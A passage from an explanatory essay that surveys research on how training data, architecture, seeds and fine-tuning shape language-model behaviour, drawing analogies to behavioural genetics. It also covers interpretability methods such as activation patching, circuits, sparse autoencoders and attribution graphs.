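Retraining avoids this limitation. Sindlinger and colleagues tested 3,221 facts for which the two names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. Their Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of them. After they removed the supporting sentences and trained again, the new model failed on 261 of these, or about 40%. It still got the others right, probably because those facts had causes besides the removed sentences. The new model also got about 160 facts right that the first model had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. Removing a fact can eliminate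 a competing wrong answer to another question. For example, a model that hasn't learned about Warsaw may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital.

### Reasoning and grammar

Among the most influential documents, Ruis and colleagues found only two answers to reasoning questions for the smaller model and none for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did include documents containing the result of a step, but these ranked below the top 500, so the absence of answers from the sample does not fully explain the finding.

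Many of the influential documents instead explained or demonstrated a method. For the larger model, a document showing how to calculate a slope, either in code or as a formula, appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. Documents also tended to have similar influence on questions that required the same method. The correlation between the documents' influences was 0.89 for two slope questions with different numbers, while most pairs of factual questions showed almost no correlation.

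Each document also had less influence on reasoning than on factual recall, after adjusting for the amount of information in the answer. Reasoning might instead depend on a few rare documents that were not in the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant and the same patterns appeared across many questions.

Retraining experiments on grammar provide more direct evidence about a general skill. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested 15 kinds of grammatical knowledge. For each kind, they ranked the sentences with influence functions, set aside those that directly contained the construction, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the model and tested it on sentences they had not used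 for the ranking.

Removing the selected sentences reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, in every case and for all five starting models. The median additional drop was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. The influence was concentrated in the sense that the removed sentences made up only 2.5% of the corpus. But there were 60,000 of them, so a 12-point drop averages only 0.0002 points per sentence.

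These sentences mainly affected the construction that Dai and colleagues had used to choose them. Removing them lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, but on other constructions by only 0.3 points. Even when the ranking included direct examples of the construction, they made up at most 34% of the top 60,000 sentences. So a list of every sentence that contains a construction would miss most of the influential sentences.

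Direct examples of a construction can still be essential for learning it. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed all the examples they could find of four constructions, their larger models' accuracy fell to around chance or below on three of the four constructions. Their corpora, filters and constructions differed from those of Dai and colleagues, so the two results are hard to compare. In both experiments, however, the cause was a large class of sentences rather than a few individual ones.

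Some skills may depend on the overall mix of the data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes three phases in how language models learn to compare things. Controlled experiments showed that the composition of the pretraining data determines which phases occur and when. The same phases appeared in models with up to 32 billion weights.

### Where facts and skills fall

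In the larger model studied by Ruis and colleagues, the most influential documents had a greater share of the positive influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which seems to contradict the idea that influence is more diffuse for reasoning. Among the top 500 documents for questions that this model answered correctly, influence fell roughly as rank⁻⁰·³⁶ for reasoning and rank⁻⁰·³² for facts. On these curves, the first document has about nine times as much influence as the 500th for reasoning and about seven times as much for facts.

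The difference is small and could be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was an apparently irrelevant page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. But Ruis and colleagues point out that noise should affect both kinds of question, and they suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it can recall it. A document can also have a large share of the total influence but little absolute influence, if the total is small. Absolute influence is more relevant to whether removing a document would change an answer, and documents usually had more absolute influence on answers to factual questions.

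Even an accurate list of the documents that influenced one model may be of little use for another. Ruis and colleagues gave two models trained on the same data the same 36 questions and compared how much each document influenced the two models' answers. The average correlation was 0.02.

Recalled facts are therefore nearer the sparse end, and general skills such as arithmetic and grammar are nearer the diffuse end. How often the corpus states a fact probably matters as well. An obscure library's opening date may appear in only a few documents, so the model could have learned it only from those. Thousands of passages may mention that Munich is in Germany, and removing any one would probably make no noticeable difference. These conclusions apply to ordinary training text. Poisoned data, planted to change a model's behaviour, may work differently.

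## What data, architecture and chance each contribute

Two models can learn from the same documents and still generalize differently, because they may differ in architecture or in seed. To find out how much each of these matters, researchers can divide up the variation between models in the way that geneticists divide up the variation between people. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, write a trait as

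trait = G + E + G×G + G×E + E×E + noise

G and E are the effects of genes and environment when each adds to the total separately. The terms with a × are interactions, in which the effect of one cause depends on another. A trained model's behaviour splits similarly into an average, the separate effects of data, architecture and seed, and the interactions among them. This split needs no separate noise term if the training run is exactly repeatable.

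The losses in the table below come from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained two kinds of model, Llama and Mamba, each with about 420 million weights, on three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for their educational content), C4 (general web text) and The Pile (a mixed collection, here without its copyrighted parts). Llama is a Transformer, the design behind most chatbots, which has direct access to every earlier word of its input. Mamba instead compresses earlier input into a memory of fixed size. Each number is the average loss on the correct answers to five sets of test questions, so lower is better.

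| | FineWeb-Edu | The Pile | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 3.88 | 4.70 | 4.75 |
| Llama | 4.04 | 4.68 | 4.78 |

The six losses have a variance of 0.134. Replacing each loss with the average for its corpus leaves a variance of 0.132, so data account for 98% of the variation. Replacing each with the average for its architecture leaves 0.0008, or 0.6%. The remaining 1% is interaction between the two or chance, which cannot be separated with only one run per combination. Much of the data effect comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, which makes up two thirds of the gap between Mamba's losses with FineWeb-Edu and with C4.

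### Shares depend on which models are compared

The 98% figure applies only to these six models. Without FineWeb-Edu, the variance is about 85 times smaller, although data still account for 90% of it. If all the models had been trained on C4, data would account for none of it. Data also matter less when researchers compare random subsets of one dataset instead of different corpora. Vary and colleagues measured a noise ratio for an image classifier, which implies that the choice of subset accounted for only 23% of the variation in its outputs and the seed for 77%.

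Heritability estimates also depend on how much genes and environments vary in the population studied. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is low because most of the differences come from accidents. If a country gave all its children the same diet, the heritability of height there would rise without any change in anyone's DNA.

The shares also don't apply to any one model. Among rectangles of nearly equal height, width accounts for almost all the variation in area, but nobody can work out how much of one rectangle's area is due to its width. Similarly, the 98% doesn't mean that data produced 98% of what a particular model does.

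### Data against architecture

The main experiment in *LLMs on the Line* used over 6,000 checkpoints, saved copies of models at various points in training. For each checkpoint, Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted the loss on test questions against the loss on ordinary text. Checkpoints from the same recipe fall on a curve of the form

test loss ≈ K × (text loss − a)ᵏ + b

where a and b are the lowest losses that the recipe can reach, and K and k set the shape of the curve. The curve describes how well a given skill at predicting text carries over to the test questions.

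Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly. Switching from Llama to Mamba barely moved it. How the model splits text into word fragments had a small effect, and model size, the length of the training passages and the training algorithm's settings had almost none. They concluded that developers should choose data for generalization and can choose an architecture for efficiency. Because they could not train every combination, they changed one factor at a time while matching the others, so they learned little about how the factors interact.

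The comparison also leaves out one of the main ways architecture matters, which is that a better design may need much less training to reach a given text loss. The curve only compares models that have already reached that loss. An average over test questions can also hide a large difference in one skill.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, found a difference between architectures that standard benchmarks did not reveal. He trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens. Some were Transformers, and the rest were "linear" models that, like Mamba, keep a memory of fixed size. Linear models matched or beat Transformers on the average of 13 standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu then gave each model a few short statements of people's birth years, mixed with 500 tokens of unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. Every linear model did worse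 than the Transformers of its size. The benchmarks did not show this weakness at finding information in the input because they mostly test knowledge stored in the weights, which linear models are good at.

Allen-Zhu had predicted this from experiments with much smaller models. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. In one task, the model reads a list of links between items and must name the item a certain number of steps along the chain, without writing out the steps. Transformers could follow chains two to four times as long as linear models, but linear models stored about 40% more knowledge.

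A small change to the architecture can also have a large effect on one of these skills. Allen-Zhu's Canon layers add a weighted sum of the previous three word fragments' internal numbers to each fragment's own. They increase the number of weights in a Transformer by at most 0.15%, yet they increased the length of chain it could follow by 200–400%. In ordinary pretraining with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion fragments, most such differences were too small to distinguish from the variation of 2–4 percentage points between seeds. With more training, the differences became detectable but stayed modest, and Canon layers raised the benchmark average by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

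Position encoding, the part of a Transformer that represents word order, can matter even more. Learned absolute encoding stores a separate set of numbers for each position. Rotary encoding makes the connection between two words depend on the distance between them. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize (2026)* describes small Transformers that had to copy, at each position, the symbol from three places earlier. The training sequences had at most 16 symbols. On sequences of 48 symbols, the model with rotary encoding was right every time, and the one with absolute encoding was right 37% of the time. Both had the same training data, so the choice of encoding accounts for the difference.

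But rotary encoding isn't always better for long inputs, and its effect depends on the task. *Distance generalization in transformers (2026)* describes it as poor at handling inputs longer than those in training, and cites a study in which Transformers with no position encoding did best. In *Extrapolation by Association (2025)*, rotary encoding consistently did better than no encoding when models had to transfer the ability to handle long inputs from one task to a related one.

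In these experiments, architecture matters when the training data leave open what the model should do. For example, training on sequences of up to 16 symbols doesn't establish what to do at position 40. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately left the rule open when they trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every answer right by checking the nesting or by counting each kind of bracket.

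All the models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Most models either accepted these strings, as the counting rule would, or rejected them, as the nesting rule would. The number of layers had a large effect, as did weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, and which one they learned also depended on the seed.

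### Pretraining against fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, so an unwanted behaviour could come from either stage. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated this for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement first described in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. To measure it, they asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether the share should exceed 74%. The score is the difference between the answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

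Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the sets of instructions and answers that other developers had used to fine-tune them. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, a swap they call cross-tuning, with three different seeds for each of the four combinations. Models with the same instruction data should have similar bias scores if biases come from fine-tuning, while models with the same pretrained base should if biases come from pretraining.

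The models' scores depended more on the pretrained base than on the instruction data. If each model's 32 scores are treated as the coordinates of a point, models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Models with the same instruction data were 1.24 apart, and those with different instruction data were 1.28 apart. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned also grouped by base.

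These distances also suggest that the base explains only a minority of the variation. The study reports the Calinski-Harabasz index, which for two groups containing n models in total equals (n − 2)B/W, where B is the variation between the groups and W the variation within them. The published values imply that the base accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in bias scores and the instruction data for 13%, while a random division of the models accounted for about 9%. Most of the variation was therefore between models with the same base, and some of it came from the fine-tuning seed. Scores averaged over the three seeds correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original fine-tuned models.

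The experiment also does not isolate pretraining data as the cause of the base model's effect, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their corpora. Each comes from a single pretraining run, so part of the difference could be due to the pretraining seed. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change. Both instruction sets were also general-purpose, and data written to produce or remove a particular bias might have a much larger effect.

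### Models that differ only in seed

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, isolated the effect of the pretraining seed by training 278 small Transformers that differed in nothing else. The data described an artificial world of 5,175 cities, each with a code name. It contained statements such as the distance between two cities, but not the coordinates used to calculate them. To predict the statements well, a model had to learn something like a map.

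Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on the new task of finding the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training questions, all four cities were in the Americas or all four elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two regions. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The models' final pretraining losses lay within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization. Of the 278 models, 62 scored above that threshold and only 15 reached 0.30. Just two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining losses, so pretraining loss did little to identify them. Accuracy on questions like those in training was also a poor guide, because models that failed the mixed questions did well on those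 too.

Yang and Park also tried to separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order. They trained a model for every combination of starting weights and data order from ten seeds, which gave 100 models including the originals. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders (the correlation was −0.12) or how well its data order would do with other starting weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the seeds it came from (0.30 and 0.25).

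Good results therefore seem to need a particular combination of starting weights and data order. But the grid has only one run for each pairing, so it is also consistent with a simpler possibility, that any change to a run, however small, produces a new random result from the same distribution. In that case, no starting weights or data orders would be good in general.

Yang and Park compared the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds by fine-tuning seven pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the results. But they had picked the seven models to cover the whole range of scores, which made pretrained models look more varied than they usually are. Two came from the 15 best models (5% of the population), and only two came from the 216 that failed to generalize (78%).

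In a repeat of the experiment with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds, the share fell to 73.6%. The standard deviation in this sample was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of the same model. The typical scores of the seven hand-picked models had a standard deviation of about 0.13. So the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed, but most pairs of pretrained models differ much less than the range of 0.07 to 0.50 suggests.

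The lucky and unlucky models differed in how they represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates as part of a model's internal activity, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Accuracy stayed at 0.17 when they gave each city another city's coordinates. They also trained two poor models to imitate the internal activity of one of the best, which raised their scores to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate that model's outputs left both at 0.07.

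### Stable averages and unstable answers

Other evidence suggests a much smaller role for chance in pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and the training loss suddenly jumped in both.

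Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, this means two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. Accuracy can still be stable, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. If each of 1,000 answers had an independent 50% chance of being right, the standard deviation of accuracy across models would be only 1.6 percentage points.

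Yang and Park also used the ten seeds of the 410-million-weight model, fine-tuning each on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They then asked the models which country certain people live in. The models had seen similar questions about other people. Accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across the seeds. Models with nearly the same benchmark results can therefore differ a good deal in how they generalize after fine-tuning.

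Seeds matter least where the data are plentiful. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from five of the seeds assigned to each possible next word. The models agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start, even though each model had become better at predicting text. Over all words, the larger models slowly grew more alike from about step 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, while the smallest never did. Chance may therefore matter less in much larger models, but the largest one tested had 410 million weights.

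### Whether the effects add up

Dividing variation into shares is most useful when interactions are small, as they mostly are in human genetics. Kelemen and colleagues trained neural networks to predict 28 traits from the DNA of 125,000 people. They compared networks that could represent interactions between variants with networks that could only add up their effects. For the typical trait, allowing interactions increased the explained share of variation by a relative 6.9%. Even these networks did only 93% as well as existing polygenic scores, which add up effects without interactions. Including environmental measurements, such as lifestyle, made little difference.

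Part of the 6.9% may not come from interaction. A combination of two variants can serve as a marker for a third, unmeasured variant, which makes a purely additive effect look like an interaction. Kelemen and colleagues found that networks allowed to use interactions did 3.7% better even on simulated traits that had none, so they adjusted for this effect.

However, genetic effects can look additive statistically even when the underlying biology isn't. Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale*, examined people with no, one or two damaged copies of a gene. If effects are additive, two damaged copies should have twice the effect of one. Across 55 traits and nearly 400,000 people, an additive test found 373 links between genes and traits, while a test for departures from additivity found 11. But of the 21 genes with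 a clear effect on the blood level of their own protein, six departed from additivity. Two damaged copies of the skin gene FLG reduced lung function, while one had no detectable effect.

Such effects are hard to see in a population because people rarely have two damaged copies. Suppose each copy is independently damaged with probability q, and the trait changes by 1 only if both are. The trait's variance is q²(1 − q²). Damage to one copy changes the trait by q on average, because the other copy is damaged with probability q. The two copies together contribute an additive variance of 2 × q² × q(1 − q). Dividing this by the total variance gives an additive share of 2q/(1 + q).

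| Probability q | Additive share | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.0001 |

An additive model captures most of the variance when damage is common, even though neither copy has any effect without the other. When damage is rare, there is almost no variance, and the model captures almost none of it. Lassen and colleagues therefore note that recessive effects are probably more common than their count of 11 suggests.

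The same calculation applies to two interchangeable documents that state the same fact. A random deletion of 1% of the data removes both documents in one trial out of 10,000. MAGIC's additive predictions were very accurate for deletions of that size, but they would have been accurate even if many documents could replace one another.

Larger choices in training often interact strongly. In the bracket experiment, weight decay made the counting rule more likely in models with one or three layers and the nesting rule more likely in models with two, so its effect cannot simply be added to that of depth. Allen-Zhu found a similar dependence between two parts of an architecture. A linear design called Gated DeltaNet outperformed a simpler one, gated linear attention, at every size, but after he added Canon layers to both, their benchmark averages were within 0.3 points. Gated DeltaNet was probably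 already mixing neighbouring words in much the same way as Canon layers do, so combining the two added little.

The size of the changes may explain much of the contrast with genetics. Most people differ from the average by thousands of tiny genetic effects, and the effects of small changes tend to sum even in a complicated system, for the same reason that a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Removing 1% of a fine-tuning dataset is also a small change, but replacing a corpus or an architecture is a large one, and there is little reason to expect the effects of large changes to sum.

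### The gloomy prospect

In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. Studies of twins and adopted children had suggested that the family environment did little to make siblings alike, and that much of the variation in personality came from experiences siblings don't share. Plomin and Daniels hoped researchers would find systematic causes, such as parents treating their children differently. They also raised the "gloomy prospect" that the important experiences might be unsystematic events, such as accidents and illnesses.

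Eric Turkheimer argued in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000) that the gloomy prospect had largely come true. Measured differences between siblings' environments explained only a few percent of the variation in how the siblings turned out. Turkheimer did not conclude that experiences have no effect. A missed train may change one person's life and do nothing to another's, depending on everything else that happens to them. A study that averages over many people will then find no effect, even though missing a train changed some of their lives. He expected the effects of individual genes on behaviour to be similarly hard to identify. Later studies found thousands of variants whose effects are tiny but consistent enough to replicate in new samples, so for genes the prospect was less gloomy than it might have been.

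The order of the training data affected how well Yang and Park's models generalized, but an order that went with a good result for one set of starting weights was no better than any other for the rest. Data order resembles Turkheimer's missed train in this respect. If this result is typical, a larger study would not produce a list of good orders, because no order has a consistent effect. The part of MAGIC's prediction error that comes from the seed has the same source.

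Researchers could repeat a training run with a single batch moved and measure the difference. That would explain one model's behaviour without revealing anything general about batches. Chance events in training may, however, have a common result that is easier to study than the events themselves. In Yang and Park's lucky runs, every model had to form a usable map of the cities, however training produced it, and the map could be copied. But Yang and Park found no reliable way to recognise a good map in advance. Their best test, which checks whether a simple calculation can recover the answer from a pretrained model's internal activity, placed only seven of the 15 best models in its top tenth.

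## How many internal parts a behaviour depends on

Yang and Park could not work out which chance events had given some models a usable map, but when they changed a model's internal activity, its answers improved. Experiments like this are the basis of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers take the weights as given and look for the parts of the calculation that produce a behaviour. This explains how a model does something, but to explain why training produced those parts, researchers would also have to trace them back to the training data.

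### Changing a part and watching the output

A Transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons, which work on one word position at a time. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the running set of numbers that later layers use.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts that do arithmetic in Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They used a method called activation patching. To study the problem "226 − 68 =", they first ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of every part. They then ran the original problem, replaced one part's activity with the recorded value, and let the rest of the calculation continue. If the part helps determine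 the answer, the replacement should make 158 less likely or 38 more likely. They scored each part by

effect = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the same probability after it. If the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1), or 1.5.

Patching comes close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the researcher sets the part's activity directly and changes nothing earlier in the calculation. Unlike studies of training data, each test needs only a run of the finished model, and variation between seeds doesn't obscure the result because the weights stay the same.

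Researchers can also remove a part by setting its activity to zero or fixing it at its average over many inputs. The choice affects what the test measures. An average over arithmetic problems still contains the information those problems share, such as the fact that a number should come next. Fixing parts at this average can help explain why the model answered 158 rather than 157, but not why it answered with a number at all.

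### Two circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced an early circuit by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name. With the other heads fixed at their average outputs, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for Mary over John.

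Nikankin and colleagues measured how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (C − E) / (M − E)

Faithfulness is (C − E)/(M − E), where M is the whole model's score for the correct answer, C is the score with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, and E is the score with every part fixed this way. If M is 1, E is 0.2 and C is 0.968, faithfulness is 0.768/0.8, or 96%. The measured average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division was also 96%. The circuit contained only a few attention heads but most of the layers of neurons.

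A whole layer is a very large part, so they then tested individual neurons in the 16 middle and late layers, where the answer forms. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons for each operation, plus the attention heads and early layers that the circuit also needs. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation.

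Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even. Each rule raises the scores of many wrong answers, but more rules raise the score of the correct answer. If one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both.

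When Nikankin and colleagues removed every neuron for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The remaining rules were often enough to produce the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched several of a problem's rules brought accuracy close to zero. Removing a few parts can therefore disrupt a behaviour that takes far more parts to reproduce.

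The rules did not make the model's mistakes easy to predict. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. The circuit also covers only problems that use small whole numbers and that the model can already solve. Schoolbook arithmetic can be described briefly, but the model's method involves thousands of neurons, so behaviour on a simple task can still depend on many internal parts.

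### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Many neurons are harder to describe than these. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We can measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of its two numbers by the corresponding neuron's activation and adding the results. When only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and treating negative readings as zero leaves only the correct one. When the first two concepts are present together, their readings are only 0.5 each. This works well as long as few concepts occur at once,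 but the first neuron's activation doesn't identify a concept by itself.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites the model's internal activity x as a sum of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the activity, and each f, which is never negative, says how strongly that feature is present. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts the features to make

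(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

as small as possible. The second term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most and give it a label, such as "Texas".

The sparsity penalty pushes a sparse autoencoder to describe activity with few features, so a short list of features is only weak evidence that the model itself uses few parts. STRIDE's assumption that most influences are zero creates the same difficulty. Changing the features in the original model and checking the output gives stronger evidence.

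### Tracing one answer at a time

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) combined such features into attribution graphs. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model in public use at the time, and trained a substitute for its neurons with 30 million features. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a single prompt, how strongly each contributed to later features, and which ones led to the output. Extra nodes represent the difference between the substitute and the real model. The researchers then removed weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

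One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with features for California, and it answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a second, more direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas.

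For 36 + 59, one set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. This is similar to the overlapping rules in Llama3-8B. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which the graph did not show.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text without written sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication, 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A part that does one recognisable thing can contribute to many unrelated behaviours, as a gene can, so removing it to change one of them would probably affect the others.

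The set of important parts also varied between prompts with the same meaning. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped 27 features as common to the three languages. Twenty of these were active for all three prompts, but only ten were important enough to stay in all three graphs. To make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to raise the synonym features to six times their usual strength. Perhaps other parts, missing from the simplified graph, were still making the opposite more likely.

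Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is an informal estimate of how often researchers learned something interesting, so it can't be compared with the 96% faithfulness of the arithmetic circuit. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method takes as given which tokens each attention head attends to, although one of the most important steps in the "small" example depended on this.

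### What the features leave out

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaced a model's own activations, performance usually fell to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The autoencoder's features therefore did not capture everything that matters to the model's performance. This loss came from one autoencoder at one layer, and studying a circuit requires several.

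Published results often made the damage look smaller because they reported the change in loss, and small changes matter more when the loss is already low. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which unlimited compute could remove 0.3, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of what remains. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would have 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 left to remove, for a loss of 2.13. A 6% rise in loss therefore cancels the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute. In a reply, the researcher Neel Nanda agreed that the problem was real but noted that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute.

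The activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct could contain a few important features, many weak ones, or structure that doesn't divide into features at all. Geneticists faced a similar question about missing heritability, and found that much of it came from variants whose effects were too weak to detect individually. If the same is true here, researchers have labelled the features with the largest effects but have yet to identify most of the others.

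### A second look at neurons

Several researchers argued in 2026 that the move away from neurons was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata traces much of the early confusion to flaws in one image classifier, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. He suggests that many neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings started with a single meaning and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

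Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and its audits preliminary, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher considers.

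In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero on each run, and the loss rose by 2.9%. On the supposed figures above, a rise of that size from a loss of 2.0 would make the model about as good as one trained with a third of the compute. The result also doesn't show that the model needs only 7.8% of its neurons, because different neurons are strongly active on different inputs.

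Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. This test is demanding because a vague description would not give the right activation strength for each word.

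A behaviour can depend on many neurons even when each one is easy to describe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in prompts about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but these subjects rarely come up together. Yet they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. Recalling a fact can therefore involve many parts of the model, even though it depends on few training documents compared with other behaviours.

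### Networks trained with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to have smaller circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for training to spread a task across the network.

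For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with a similar loss. The number of parts behind a behaviour therefore depends on how developers train the model as well as on how complicated the behaviour is.

At a given size, models with fewer non-zero weights predicted text less well. Larger models had a better balance between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and training such networks is very inefficient. The method also does not simplify the large models that people already use.

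### When other parts compensate
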